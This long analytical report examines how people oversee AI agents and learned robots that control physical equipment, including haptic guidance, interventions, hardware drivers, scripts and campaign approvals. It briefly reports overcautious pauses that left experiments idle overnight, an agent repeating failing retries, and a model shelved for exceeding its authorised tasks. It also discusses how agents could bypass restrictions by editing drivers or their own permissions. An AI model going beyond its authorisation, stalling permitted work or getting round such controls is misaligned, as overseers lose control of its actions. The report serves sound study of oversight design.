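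van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues, in *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation*, tested what happens when the guidance is wrong. The group included David Abbink, a leading researcher on this form of control. Fourteen people used a force-feedback handle to put a simulated welding tool into a tube with 0.1 mm of clearance. The guidance worked like a spring that pulled the hand towards a planned path, with a maximum force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. In some runs the planned path was 7.5 or 17.5 mm too high or too low. At the spring's full stiffness, the larger error would produce a pull of about 5 newtons in the wrong direction.

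The times below are for the better of the two force-feedback settings. The right-hand column shows the sum of the average times for the four stages of the task: approaching the tube, making contact, inserting the tool and rotating it.

| Guidance | Inserting the tool | All four stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 s | 15.8 s |
| Accurate | 3.0 s | 10.9 s |
| 7.5 mm too high | 4.0 s | 11.8 s |
| 7.5 mm too low | 5.6 s | 13.8 s |
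| 17.5 mm too high | 5.5 s | 14.2 s |
| 17.5 mm too low | 10.2 s | 19.6 s |

Small errors reduced the benefit of guidance, but people still finished sooner on average than without it. The largest downward error doubled the insertion time, mainly because a sideways force makes a tight-fitting tool jam. The direction of the error also mattered, probably because of where the gripper held the tool. Real systems can have errors of similar size. Van Oosterhout and colleagues mention a handling system for the ITER fusion reactor that can sag 80 mm from its computed position, and say that even a real-time model may be off by about 5 mm.

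All the participants were strong enough to overpower a 10-newton force, and they knew that the guidance might be inaccurate. But they had to work out which force was wrong. The overhead camera didn't show vertical errors, and they felt both the guidance and the contact with the tube through the same handle. The researchers expected sharper force feedback to help people detect bad guidance, but found no evidence that it did. When the tool jammed, participants seemed confused about what was happening.

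In an earlier pilot, several operators rested the weight of their arm on the guidance force. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a person who does it may be relying on the AI without having decided to trust it. The main experiment used a virtual tool, so a jam could not break a part. Operators who feared damage might have stopped sooner.

### Interruptions that become training data

A person and an AI can also take turns. During training, a learned policy (a neural network that chooses the robot's next movement from camera images and sensor readings) runs the arm, while a person on the loop watches and interrupts when the policy is about to fail. The person steers for a second or two and gives control back, and the software stores the correction so that the policy can learn from it.

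*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, the best-known system of this kind. The trainer first steers the robot through 20 to 30 successful examples. The robot then practises, and a separate image classifier rewards it only when it completes the task. The trainer interrupts to correct the robot with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. The software keeps one store for demonstrations and another for all experience. It saves the trainer's corrections in both, but the robot's own movements only in the experience store. Because it learns equally from both stores, the corrections have more influence than their number alone would give them.

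In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps whatever leads to reward, so it can find a faster movement than the one a person showed it. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, including inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt, and in all 10 trials of assembling an IKEA shelf. A comparison method that mostly imitated people averaged 49.7%. Average task time fell from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds, and most tasks needed between 1 and 2.5 hours of training. The intervention rate, the share of time steps in which the person was steering, fell to 0% by the end of training on the tasks for which the team plotted it.

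The corrections mattered on the harder tasks. Without them, and with 200 demonstrations instead of 20, the same method inserted memory cards in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. Even after 100 successes in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be up to about 3%, or as many as 30 failures a day in a factory that makes 1,000 insertions daily.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *ReF-HIL* to learn more from each interruption. The software treats the last second or so before a person steps in as behaviour to avoid, and the trainer can also mark situations from which the robot could not have recovered. A "Human Action Fence" keeps what the robot learns close to movements that people have made. The fence is part of the learned model, not an enforced limit, so it can't be relied on to keep the arm away from somebody's hand.

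They compared their method with HIL-SERL and with HG-DAgger, which imitates people's corrections. The figures show the share of 60 trials in which the robot succeeded without help:

| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 86.7% | 16.7% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 100% | 76.7% | 1.7% |
| Fit a gear | 95% | 38.3% | 6.7% |
| Insert a plug | 91.7% | 5% | 0% |
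| Route a two-branched cable | 95% | 5% | 0% |

ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task. On plug insertion, it later needed no human intervention. On cable routing, it also needed none after about 70 minutes, while a version that kept penalising the robot for departing from a human-derived example succeeded 45% of the time and still needed a person for 11.3% of the steps.

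HIL-SERL's collapse is hard to interpret. It easily beat HG-DAgger in its developers' tests, but here it did worse than HG-DAgger on every task. Luo and colleagues gave all the methods the same demonstrations and update schedule, but they had to adapt the older software to their robot, and most of the original tasks had needed more than an hour of training. The results are good evidence that ReF-HIL works in the setup where it was tested, but they are only weak evidence that HIL-SERL doesn't work. The repeated trials also tested only one trained policy per task, so they don't show how often retraining would work as well.

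How much the robot improves also depends on who corrects it. Smith and colleagues blended the person's commands with the policy's during each interruption instead of giving the person full control. After five rounds of corrections by two of the paper's authors, the robot scooped almonds successfully in 50% of trials, compared with 15% after full handovers, and put away a can in 70%, compared with 40%. The gains were smaller when 14 novices made the corrections. On the almond task, training on novices' full handovers reduced success to zero, so taking control to rescue one scoop may make the robot worse at later ones.

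### Who decides when control changes hands

A falling intervention rate can mean that the robot has improved or that the person has stopped watching. The studies above avoided this ambiguity by testing the final policies without human help. In everyday use, a supervisor may miss a failure or need time to resume control, so several groups have automated the decision to call for help.

*AutoIntervene* (2026) monitors whether the camera view and the policy's next movements resemble situations that the policy can handle. If they don't, it transfers control to the operator, then takes it back when the policy's proposed movements look sound again. The operator holds a pair of "leader" arms that move with the robot's arms while the policy is in charge, so their hands are already in the right position when they have to take over. However, the software controls when the person steers, and a failure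 that it doesn't detect will not trigger a handover.

Automatic detection could let one person look after several robots. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier method. ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at the start, partly because it rewinds the robot to an earlier position after a failure, so it had more room to improve.

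Training can sometimes proceed without a person. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automatic interventions replaced human ones, and the robot reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. This saves labour, but leaves nobody to object when the robot earns the reward through an undesirable movement.

Control can pass in the other direction when a person starts a task and the robot finishes it. In *I See What You Want* (2026), a model uses the operator's movements to generate a description of what they appear to be doing, which a vision-language-action model then takes as its instruction. An error here is more serious than in blending, because the person no longer contributes to each movement. But because the description is in words, a system could show it to the operator and wait for approval before taking over.

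### A learned robot on the factory floor

Laboratory results don't reliably predict how much help a robot will need in production. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), Siemens describes its attempt to automate a packaging task at one of its factories in Erlangen, Germany. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, put it into a cardboard package and press it flat so that the lid would close. The team retrained π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, on 2,535 examples from about 10 hours of people steering the arms with a virtual-reality headset's tracking system.

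The final success rate "did not meet expectations", but the paper doesn't give the rate. The admission is credible because a company has little reason to make its own project look worse than it was. In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up more than one bag. The failure percentages for the last trial fit either 13 or 26 failures, and the bin held 30 bags, so the robot probably succeeded with 17 at most.

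People supplied the training data in this project, but no remote operator was available to take over when the robot failed in test runs. Zhu and colleagues recommend adding one. Their operators had recorded examples of recovery by deliberately steering the robot into a bad position and then out again, and the team suspected that these staged failures differed from the model's own. Having an operator take over during real failures would give better data, and in production it could also keep the line moving.

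When a remote operator backs up a robot, the share of its work that counts as autonomous depends on how one measures it. Suppose a robot packs 100 boxes, and an operator helps with 20 of them, steering for a tenth of the time each of those takes. The robot was in control for 98% of the time but packed only 80% of the boxes alone. Both figures are accurate. A supplier would naturally prefer the first, but a factory deciding how many operators to employ needs the second, along with how often two robots need help at once.

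## How an AI agent's command reaches laboratory and factory equipment

When a person and an AI steer one robot arm together, the person can see or feel the AI's contribution as the arm moves. In supervisory control, the agent's decision passes through several layers of software before anything moves, and a person or program can change or refuse the command at each layer.

### From a goal to a hot flask

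Suppose that an agent now runs the heater for the chemist who wants a mixture held at 80 °C for an hour.

| Stage | What it contains | Who or what can still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make this compound, in at least this yield | The chemist |
| Plan | 80 °C for an hour, stirrer on | The agent, or a person who reviews the plan |
| Code | Set 80 °C, wait, read the temperature, switch off | The agent until the code runs, a reviewer, or a program that checks the code |
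| Driver | The heater's own version of "set temperature" | Whoever wrote the driver, or a range check inside it |
| Device | Power flowing to the heating element | A thermostat, a cut-out, or a person at the switch |
| Measurement | A reading of 79.6 °C | Nobody, for the heating already done, but a faulty probe can distort the next decision |

A mistake is easiest to catch near the top of the table, where the reasons for the numbers are still available. A chemist who reads the plan can ask why the agent chose 80 °C. Someone who reads only the code or the driver command sees the temperature without the reason for it. A range check will reject 800 °C, but it will accept 80 °C whether the flask holds water or diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C.

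The measurement affects what the agent does next. If the temperature probe has slipped out of the flask, it will read close to room temperature, and an agent that trusts the reading will send valid commands for more heat.

### A common driver for many machines

Most instruments have their own programming interface, so connecting a few of them usually takes specialists weeks or months. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices. MHS grew out of a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and it also works with other companies' models.

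The central part is a standard driver with two basic kinds of command. "Read" gets a value, such as the current temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also lets an agent discover connected devices through a common format, without a custom program for every pair of machines.

An agent also needs facts that the code doesn't contain, such as a robot arm's weight. Users write these facts into the driver as tags in ordinary language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions about their equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent reads this file before it operates the device.

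It can then send commands through a command line, code files, or the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024 to connect AI applications with software and data. Arco Bast, a Janelia scientist who helped start the project, says that for the researcher, "running an experiment looks like asking Claude to start it" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*).

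Whoever fills in the tags controls part of every later action, perhaps months in advance. If a student enters the heater's maximum as 210 °C instead of 120 °C, the agent will treat 210 °C as the limit, and so may everyone who relies on the reference file. An agent that interviews the user might catch the error, but it might also record the wrong number.

It is harder to establish how a sentence in a tag becomes a limit that software enforces. *Holding the Light* (2026), from QuEra, a quantum computer company that tested the standard, describes bounds, interlocks and emergency stops that act at the hardware interface, independently of the model. But Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* noted that Anthropic had not announced a public schema. Without the text of the standard, an outsider cannot check what happens to a limit that the user described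 vaguely or forgot to mention.

A laboratory that lets an agent read anything and reviews only its write commands can also miss physical actions. Some measurements use up material or expose a specimen to light, as elmerdata.ai points out in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog post drafted with AI help. The software may still label these measurements "read".

Laboratories already had standards for connecting instruments. The best known, SiLA 2, dates from 2018, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, the technology company noze's commentary on the launch. noze considers the device description the new element, which is written for a model to read and includes the physical constraints. That seems right, so the quality of the descriptions will matter a great deal.

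### Scripts that run without the model

A language model takes seconds or longer to reason about each step, which is too slow for some equipment and needlessly expensive for a routine that never changes. The standard therefore lets an agent chain driver commands into a code file that runs by itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly nudged a laser and checked the beam through a camera until it learned how the adjustments worked. It then wrote a deterministic script, which always does the same thing given the same readings. After that, a single command aligned the laser without the model.

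When the model chooses each step as the work proceeds, a person watching can object to each one, but nobody can be sure beforehand what the next will be. A finished script already contains all the choices, so a person can read it before it runs, and the model can't add new steps partway through. Control therefore matters most when the agent writes the script and somebody reviews it, before the equipment acts.

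A script for the heater might set it to 80 °C, wait until the probe reads 78 °C, hold for an hour and switch off. Every line is correct, but if the probe falls out of the flask, the reading never reaches 78 °C and the heater stays on. A careful reviewer would add a line that cuts the power if the temperature hasn't risen after ten minutes. A missing line is much harder to notice than a wrong one, and whatever the reviewer misses will be repeated in every run, with no model present that might have detected the problem.

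### QuEra's laser

The most detailed evidence for this way of working comes from QuEra, whose computers control individual atoms with lasers that must hold an exact frequency. A knock or a change in temperature can break the "lock", the feedback that keeps the frequency steady, and the computer then stops. After a large disturbance, the laser may also settle at the wrong frequency and appear stable there. An expert then has to move it off that frequency with a coarse control, bring it to the right one with finer controls, and check the wavelength against an absolute reference. This takes 5 to 10 minutes, and if it happens at night, the expert has to drive to the laboratory first.

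QuEra let Claude work on the problem through MHS, on a dedicated testbed with about $700,000 of hardware. The agent proposed a recovery method, tried it on the laser, read the instruments and revised the method, often overnight. According to noze, four instances of Claude shared the work: one suggested an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script and one studied the log.

The finished program reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and runs the matching recovery. It reports success only if one signal confirms the lock and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength, which rules out a stable lock at the wrong wavelength. In QuEra's validation, it relocked the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), with 100 trials for each of seven types of disturbance. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the wavelength had not changed and about 10 to 14 seconds in the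 hardest cases. QuEra traced all five failures to one problem with the test rig, and the program did not report success in any of them.

Digital Trends reports that an earlier script, which four QuEra specialists wrote by hand, worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. How much labour the agent saved is less certain, because Digital Trends reports that the specialists spent months on the script, while a QuEra press release (2026) says two to three weeks.

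The 99.3% is a result for the script. No model took part in those trials, so they don't show how reliably Claude would operate a laser by making each decision live. Five failures in 700 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%. According to noze, the final trials also drew on the same set of disturbances that the agent had practised on. If so, they reveal less about how the script handles unfamiliar faults. Better evidence on unfamiliar faults comes from the testbed's normal operation in a busy laboratory, where the laser jumped to another frequency by itself 43 times over several weeks and the script recovered it every time. This is reassuring, but 43 successes would still be unsurprising with a failure rate of 7%. QuEra, which sells computers and so has a commercial interest in the results, had not yet moved the script to its live machines.

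QuEra states that its engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. But the agent ran overnight with nobody in the building, so some of that review must have come afterwards. QuEra also argues that no team could reasonably list by hand the hundreds of situations the script must handle. If so, no reviewer can confirm by reading the code that it handles them all. The engineers' real control probably came from choosing the test's seven kinds of fault and two conditions for success. Reading the code can still reveal a dangerous command, but it can't replace the 700 trials.

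People also kept the agent from wasting effort. Evgeny Ostroumov, the project's laser specialist, caught it more than once pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. However, noze reports that Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before steps it considered even slightly risky, which left some experiments paused all night. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was too bold. These pauses depended on the model's own judgement of risk, whereas an approval required by the equipment would apply to any model, including one that judged the risk to be lower.

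QuEra's second project kept the AI in the loop. The agent searched for a better combination of the twelve settings that determine how quiet and stable the lock is, trying roughly 12,500 combinations on the real laser. When a setting made the lock drop, the system detected this and reverted the change. The lock had been dropping 1.6 times an hour, but with the new settings it didn't drop once in a 19-hour test. QuEra then measured the noise with an instrument that the agent could not influence, which is a good precaution because a search can improve its score without improving the laser. The agent's settings matched a specialist's across most of the range and removed a noise peak that the specialist had missed.

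Trying a change and undoing it if it fails works well for a laser that recovers in seconds, but it would be dangerous for a reaction that can boil over or a robot arm with somebody standing beside it. The results are therefore little evidence of whether an agent should search freely on equipment where its mistakes would be permanent.

### Commands that pass every check

Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a standard measurement of protein concentration. The measurement needs a liquid handler (a robot that moves small, measured volumes of liquid), a robot arm and a plate reader, which measures the colour of the samples. Part of Claude's task was to find good pumping speeds for water and for a thicker protein solution. noze reports that Claude chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which Genentech's automation experts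 considered reasonable.

The protein solution also foamed. Bubbles change how much liquid the liquid handler picks up and interfere with the sensors that find the liquid's surface, so the machine returned an error. Claude treated this as a software problem and tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the failure was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. It did so for the rest of the run, and the advice was added to reusable instructions for later runs. Anthropic cites the episode in its announcement as an example of the model's limited physical reasoning.

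Limits on speed or volume would not have prevented this, because each retry was an acceptable command and the problem was the sequence. A rule requiring the system to call a person after two failures in the same well would have stopped it, even if the system could not recognize foam, but someone has to think of such a rule before the run.

Carnegie Mellon University's pilot tested more directly whether the system would block commands. The researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers in about eight hours, a job that usually takes weeks. They then deliberately created six faults, which noze lists as a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unresponsive device and an emergency stop that was already pressed. In all six cases, the system blocked the command before any hardware moved.

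This result is encouraging, but the test was very small and covered only one ability. All six conditions existed before the run began, so a check at the start could find them. The test did not include a plate slipping while the arm carried it, or a harmful instruction to equipment that was working normally. The Genentech retries would have passed that check, because every device was connected, idle and in the right place.

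The Carnegie Mellon agent was measuring how a response changed with concentration, using a harmless dye in place of a drug. The first curve fitted the data badly because the response had saturated at the highest concentrations. The agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. It accepted the second result with no human input. An expert would probably have done the same, and the researchers had designed the workflow to allow it.

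elmerdata.ai argues that the agent was using three separate permissions here: to judge whether data are good enough, to use up another plate, and to change the experiment. A device limit covers none of them. With a dye, a discarded plate costs a few dollars. With the last of a patient's tissue sample, the same decision would be irreversible, and the liquid handler would carry it out just as smoothly. Which of these permissions a person should give in advance is a question about authorisation, and the driver cannot settle it.

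### What the agent may write

Systems differ in how much code an agent may write and when it may write it. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Physical Unified Device Architecture, software developed in Singapore for self-driving laboratories. Engineers write and review a driver for each machine, and the driver provides a short list of named commands that each do one thing, such as dispensing a given volume. The agent can look up these commands and combine them into a protocol, but it can't rewrite the code that controls the device while an experiment is running.

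Before a command reaches the hardware, PUDA checks that it exists, that the required inputs are present and of the right type, and that the values are within the allowed range. The command then goes to a small program beside the instrument, which calls the reviewed driver code and sends back the result or an error. For the heater, the agent could request "set temperature, 80", but it could bypass the thermostat only if an engineer had carelessly included a command for that in the list.

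An agent may still help to improve a driver between experiments, but a person has to review the new version and the laboratory has to restart the service before anyone can use it. Ren and colleagues call this restriction "temporal and procedural", and its strength depends partly on how the laboratory sets up its computers. PUDA can run entirely on one machine, including the agent and the drivers, and the agent works through a terminal. If that terminal also lets the agent edit the driver files, the restriction holds only if the agent follows it. Keeping the drivers on a separate computer next to each instrument, as PUDA encourages for routine work, makes the restriction much harder to bypass.

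PUDA also records each run, linking every command to its time, machine and response. It can compute a digital fingerprint of a project's data, which changes if anyone later alters a measurement. Together, the record and fingerprint would help an investigator far more than the agent's own account. However, the original fingerprint must be stored where it cannot be replaced along with the data.

Ren and colleagues leave it to range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval to make sure that a command is safe, though PUDA doesn't require human approval. The design is sensible, but nobody has published a test of it. Ren and colleagues report that several laboratories have used PUDA for handling samples, making materials and measuring devices, but they don't report how often it rejected a bad command or let one through.

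An MHS script also consists of driver commands, so the two systems are more alike than they seem. PUDA specifies more clearly who may change the driver and when. The evidence for MHS is limited but stronger than that for PUDA, because MHS's partners have counted successes and failures on real equipment.

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a chemist's request into an instruction file for a liquid handler. It first asks the chemist about anything unclear, then divides the work between several specialised agents and uses software tools to calculate the amounts. The system relies on its AI model to check its own protocol against a checklist and correct any errors before producing the file.

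A checklist written by people is more useful than asking the model to look again, because it forces the model to consider points it might have skipped. But as with APEX's log, the model may overlook its own mistakes. If it has read "2 millilitres in each vial" as 2 millilitres in total, it may well read it the same way during the check. A separate program that added up the volumes and compared them with the request would not share that misunderstanding, provided somebody had entered the request correctly.

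R&D World reports that the AutoLabs team tested 20 versions of the system, running each ten times. The five test experiments ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis spread over several plates. The final version always produced instructions that the hardware's software could load for the first four experiments, and had occasional problems with the hardest. But the physical robot could fully execute only two of the five. Loading shows that a file is in the right format, but it is weak evidence that the machine can finish the work or that the chemistry is right.

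### The work that people still did

The MHS pilots involved many people, some of whom did physical work, although Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, introduced MHS by imagining microscopes that search for a molecule at all hours, with "no humans necessary".

Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, used MHS in a project to measure pollution in a California creek. When a camera detected bubbles in a tube, the system searched for connected equipment that could remove them and found a centrifuge. elmerdata.ai compared the published accounts of what happened next. In Anthropic's account, the agent sends commands to the centrifuge. In Tetsuwan's, the system also messaged a human operator, who carried the samples to the centrifuge and later back. For a few minutes of an otherwise automated run, the AI was guiding a person's physical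 work, much as a headset does in a cleanroom.

A similar gap appears between two accounts of a pilot at the University of Washington. An agent did the tedious work of watching a qPCR, a reaction that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling, where stopping at the right cycle matters. According to Anthropic's summary, the agent halted the procedure at the right moment. Elmerdata.ai reports that the agent recognised the pattern and asked the researcher whether to stop, and that the machine halted after the researcher agreed, which means a person controlled the stop.

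Larger projects have kept people for the same kinds of work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, where it designed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells. The laboratory ran over 36,000 reactions, and the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method. GPT-5 had great freedom to choose the mixtures, but people still handled the reagents and maintained and improved the protocols.

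Vendors tend to describe success in terms of what their systems do without human help. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, announced that it had used MHS to recover from errors on a group of connected instruments "without user intervention". A laboratory considering such a system would also need to know how many errors the system faced, how many it made worse, and how often somebody had to refill, reseal or carry something.

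There is less evidence from factories, since the pilots in Anthropic's announcement all took place in laboratories or on a testbed inside one. Among industrial robot makers, Doosan Robotics was testing the standard for tasks such as quality checks, and Universal Robots planned to support it. Scripts that run without the model would suit a production line, which repeats the same movements all day and whose managers want it to be predictable. But code that an engineer has approved may be wrong within months if a supplier alters a part or somebody moves a fixture. An agent could rewrite the code in minutes, and the factory would then have to decide whether the new version can go straight to the machine or has to wait for the engineer's approval.

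## What a person authorises, and at what point

A broader approval means the agent waits less often and decides more by itself. An engineer who approves only the purpose of a script may never see its code, whereas approving every new version means reading a lot of it. Similarly, the chemist with the heater can approve the single command "set 80 °C", a plan to heat the mixture for an hour and then cool it, or a campaign of 20 heatings between 60 and 90 °C.

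### One action, one plan or a whole campaign

| What the person approves | What they see beforehand | What can change without another approval |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The exact command | Nothing in the command, though conditions around it may change before it runs |
| One plan | The steps in order, and sometimes the code | Values calculated from measurements, and the steps themselves if the software can replan |
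| A campaign | The aim, the limits and the maximum number of experiments | Which experiments the agent runs, in what order, and which it repeats |

Approving a single action is only useful if the agent can't change it afterwards. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Duke University laboratory prevents such changes. An agent there writes the code that controls equipment for trapping charged atoms and molecules. A filter accepts each command only with a digital permit that matches the command's exact contents, so a permit for 80 °C would not work for 81 °C.

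Software issues most of these permits after simulating the agent's script and checking every operation against preset bounds. Each software-issued permit works once. A person issues the permits for sensitive operations, mainly those that could damage hardware irreversibly, and can let one permit cover several repeats.

But a single command doesn't show the reason for it, so "set 80 °C" looks the same in a sound procedure as in the fourth attempt at one that keeps failing.

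In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) let an agent run experiments on the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies light to more than 40 experimental stations. Losing the beam disrupts dozens of experiments, and restoring it takes at least half an hour. The agent therefore writes a complete plan showing how the steps fit together before it uses any tool, and an operator must approve anything that changes the machine's settings.

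In one example, a user asked the agent to look up how far the gaps in certain magnets had moved over the past three days, then sweep each gap through that range and back. With 30 points in each direction, one approved script made about 60 moves per magnet device. The agent wrote the plan before looking up the end points, so an operator who approved the plan then would have accepted "the largest gap of the last three days" without knowing its value. Waiting for the finished script would have let the operator check the numbers first. The software can also replan after an error, so a facility has to decide whether the old approval covers the new plan.

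### The Toronto campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* gives a detailed account of campaign approval. Chemists in Toronto had prepared 28 small wells by hand, covering six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The agent had to measure the wells and find which reaction produced the most of a particular dye. Each measurement, or injection, sends one sample through the instrument.

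The researcher tells the agent what the campaign is for, and the agent drafts the limits: the objective, the quantity to compare, the measurement method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections, and the wells it may use. Software checks that the instrument can run the method, then shows the researcher a card with the proposed limits and buttons to approve or deny them. Once the researcher approves, the agent can choose and submit measurements without asking again.

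The agent can act within the approved limits only while a separate "Agent execution" switch is on. A researcher could approve the limits in the morning and turn on the switch once the plate is in the instrument.

Software on the laboratory server checks each of the agent's requests against the approved limits and the state of the switch and emergency stop. The laboratory's record system confirms that the sample exists and that the user has access to the project. A program on the instrument's computer then checks that the method is on an approved list, that nobody else is using the instrument, and that the queue has room. As with PUDA's fixed commands, the agent can only request an action, and other software carries it out.

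The agent made 465 tool calls in the physical run. It submitted only 31 injections, so most of these calls must have read records or analysed data. The software refused or deferred 12 requests:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled execution | 1 |
| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
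| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Nine of the 12 kept the agent from wasting injections or interfering with other users. The clearest case of human authority was the request made before the researcher had enabled execution. The software blocked it, and the agent posted a message asking the researcher to review the injection and turn on the switch.

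The agent never tried to exceed the limits on budget and method, so those limits were not tested on the real instrument. A better test would deliberately submit one injection too many or request an unapproved method.

### Thirteen signatures in one night's work

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

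If the researcher had needed to approve each injection, they would have received a request every 39 minutes on average. Reading one might take only a minute, but somebody would have had to stay available throughout. If the researcher had fallen asleep, the campaign would have stopped at the next request. Waiting 20 minutes for each reply with the instrument idle would have added more than four hours to the 13 injections.

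These approvals would also have given the researcher little to judge. The method and volume were fixed, and people had prepared every sample, so only the well would have changed from one request to the next. The researcher had already told the agent to measure every well, so only the order and the repeats were left to decide. For a campaign this narrow, approving the limits once was clearly better.

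### What the campaign approval missed

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without going through the approval step.

The researcher wanted this change, and it did no harm. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, which was within the original limit. But the software checks requests against the number in the record, and it cannot distinguish a limit that a researcher approved from one that somebody entered by mistake.

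The approved limit also didn't cover all the agent's injections. With the execution switch on, the agent can submit single injections outside a campaign. It was permitted to do this, and it submitted 11 such injections before the campaign's approval, 35% of its total. Someone who reads "20 injections" on the approval card could easily take that as the most the agent can use. A single limit for both routes would be easier to understand.

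Even when a researcher approves a budget correctly, a generous limit may slow the search. The Toronto team later had the agent repeat the search using stored results and different budgets. Under tighter budgets, it typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st. The team ran that budget only once, so this result may not be typical.

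Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button during the physical campaign, so the run provides no evidence that either works. By design, the emergency stop blocks new submissions but lets the instrument finish an injection already under way. That is reasonable for a seven-minute measurement, but it would be useless on a heater that was boiling a flask dry, because the current heating would continue until it finished.

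The checks don't cover chemical hazards either. They would let the agent inject any registered sample by an approved method, however hazardous. The Toronto team proposes adding a hazard assessment before the researcher approves the limits.

### Approving a rule for changing the settings

When nobody knows the right value for a setting beforehand, a person can instead approve a rule for changing it. Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) used this method in *PACE-SIMS* at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Their instrument fires ions at a surface and identifies the fragments that come off. Each measurement destroys the spot it examines, so a bad one wastes material.

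The researcher reviews the work twice before it starts. They first check whether the proposed measurements would answer the scientific question. The agent then turns the plan into a program, which the researcher reviews, beginning with its safety limits. The agent writes these limits, the researcher approves them, and separate software enforces them. A person has to start the run by hand.

During the run, the program pauses after every measurement, and the agent must choose one of four responses:

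- accept the result and continue
- correct a setting by a formula in the plan, and measure again at a spare spot
- repeat the measurement once at a spare spot with the same settings
- stop and wait for a person

The original plan assumed that one sputtering time, the time the beam spends wearing away the surface between readings, would suit all four films in the study. But the first film's sputtering time produced 48 data points across the second film, where the plan called for 50 to 60. The formula multiplies the current time by the measured number of points and divides by the target number, so a target of 55 would shorten the time by about 13%. The agent made three such corrections, and the final times differed by 44% across the films. If the researcher had approved one fixed time, three of the four films would have fallen outside the required range.

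The session produced 35 measurements in 8.1 hours. A person attended for 40 minutes, and planning and approval took another 20 to 30. Part of the attended time went on an unexpected fault. The ion source dropped out, and when the agent repeated the measurement, the signal was about 30% too weak. The agent stopped and called an operator, who realigned the source.

Ievlev and colleagues present this as an advantage over a fixed script, which would have kept using up the sample. That's fair, although a simple program could have done the same if somebody had given it a minimum signal and told it to call a person after one repeat. This was also one session on one instrument, and Ievlev and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's judgement might differ on another day. The limits and the short list of permitted responses are therefore more dependable than the agent's judgement.

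### Changing and withdrawing permission

An approved limit is of little use if the agent can raise it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for running scientific computing tasks. Its agent can edit a user's project files without asking, but it must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) applies the same principle to physical equipment. The agent can read the control code and the drivers, but a person must approve any change to them, and the agent runs on a different computer from the one that controls the experiment.

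These restrictions shouldn't depend on the model obeying them. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

When people change a limit themselves, the change should go through the same approval as the original limit. In the Toronto campaign, a second card could have shown the old limit of 20 beside the new one of 30. Approving it would have taken seconds and left a record of who agreed to what.

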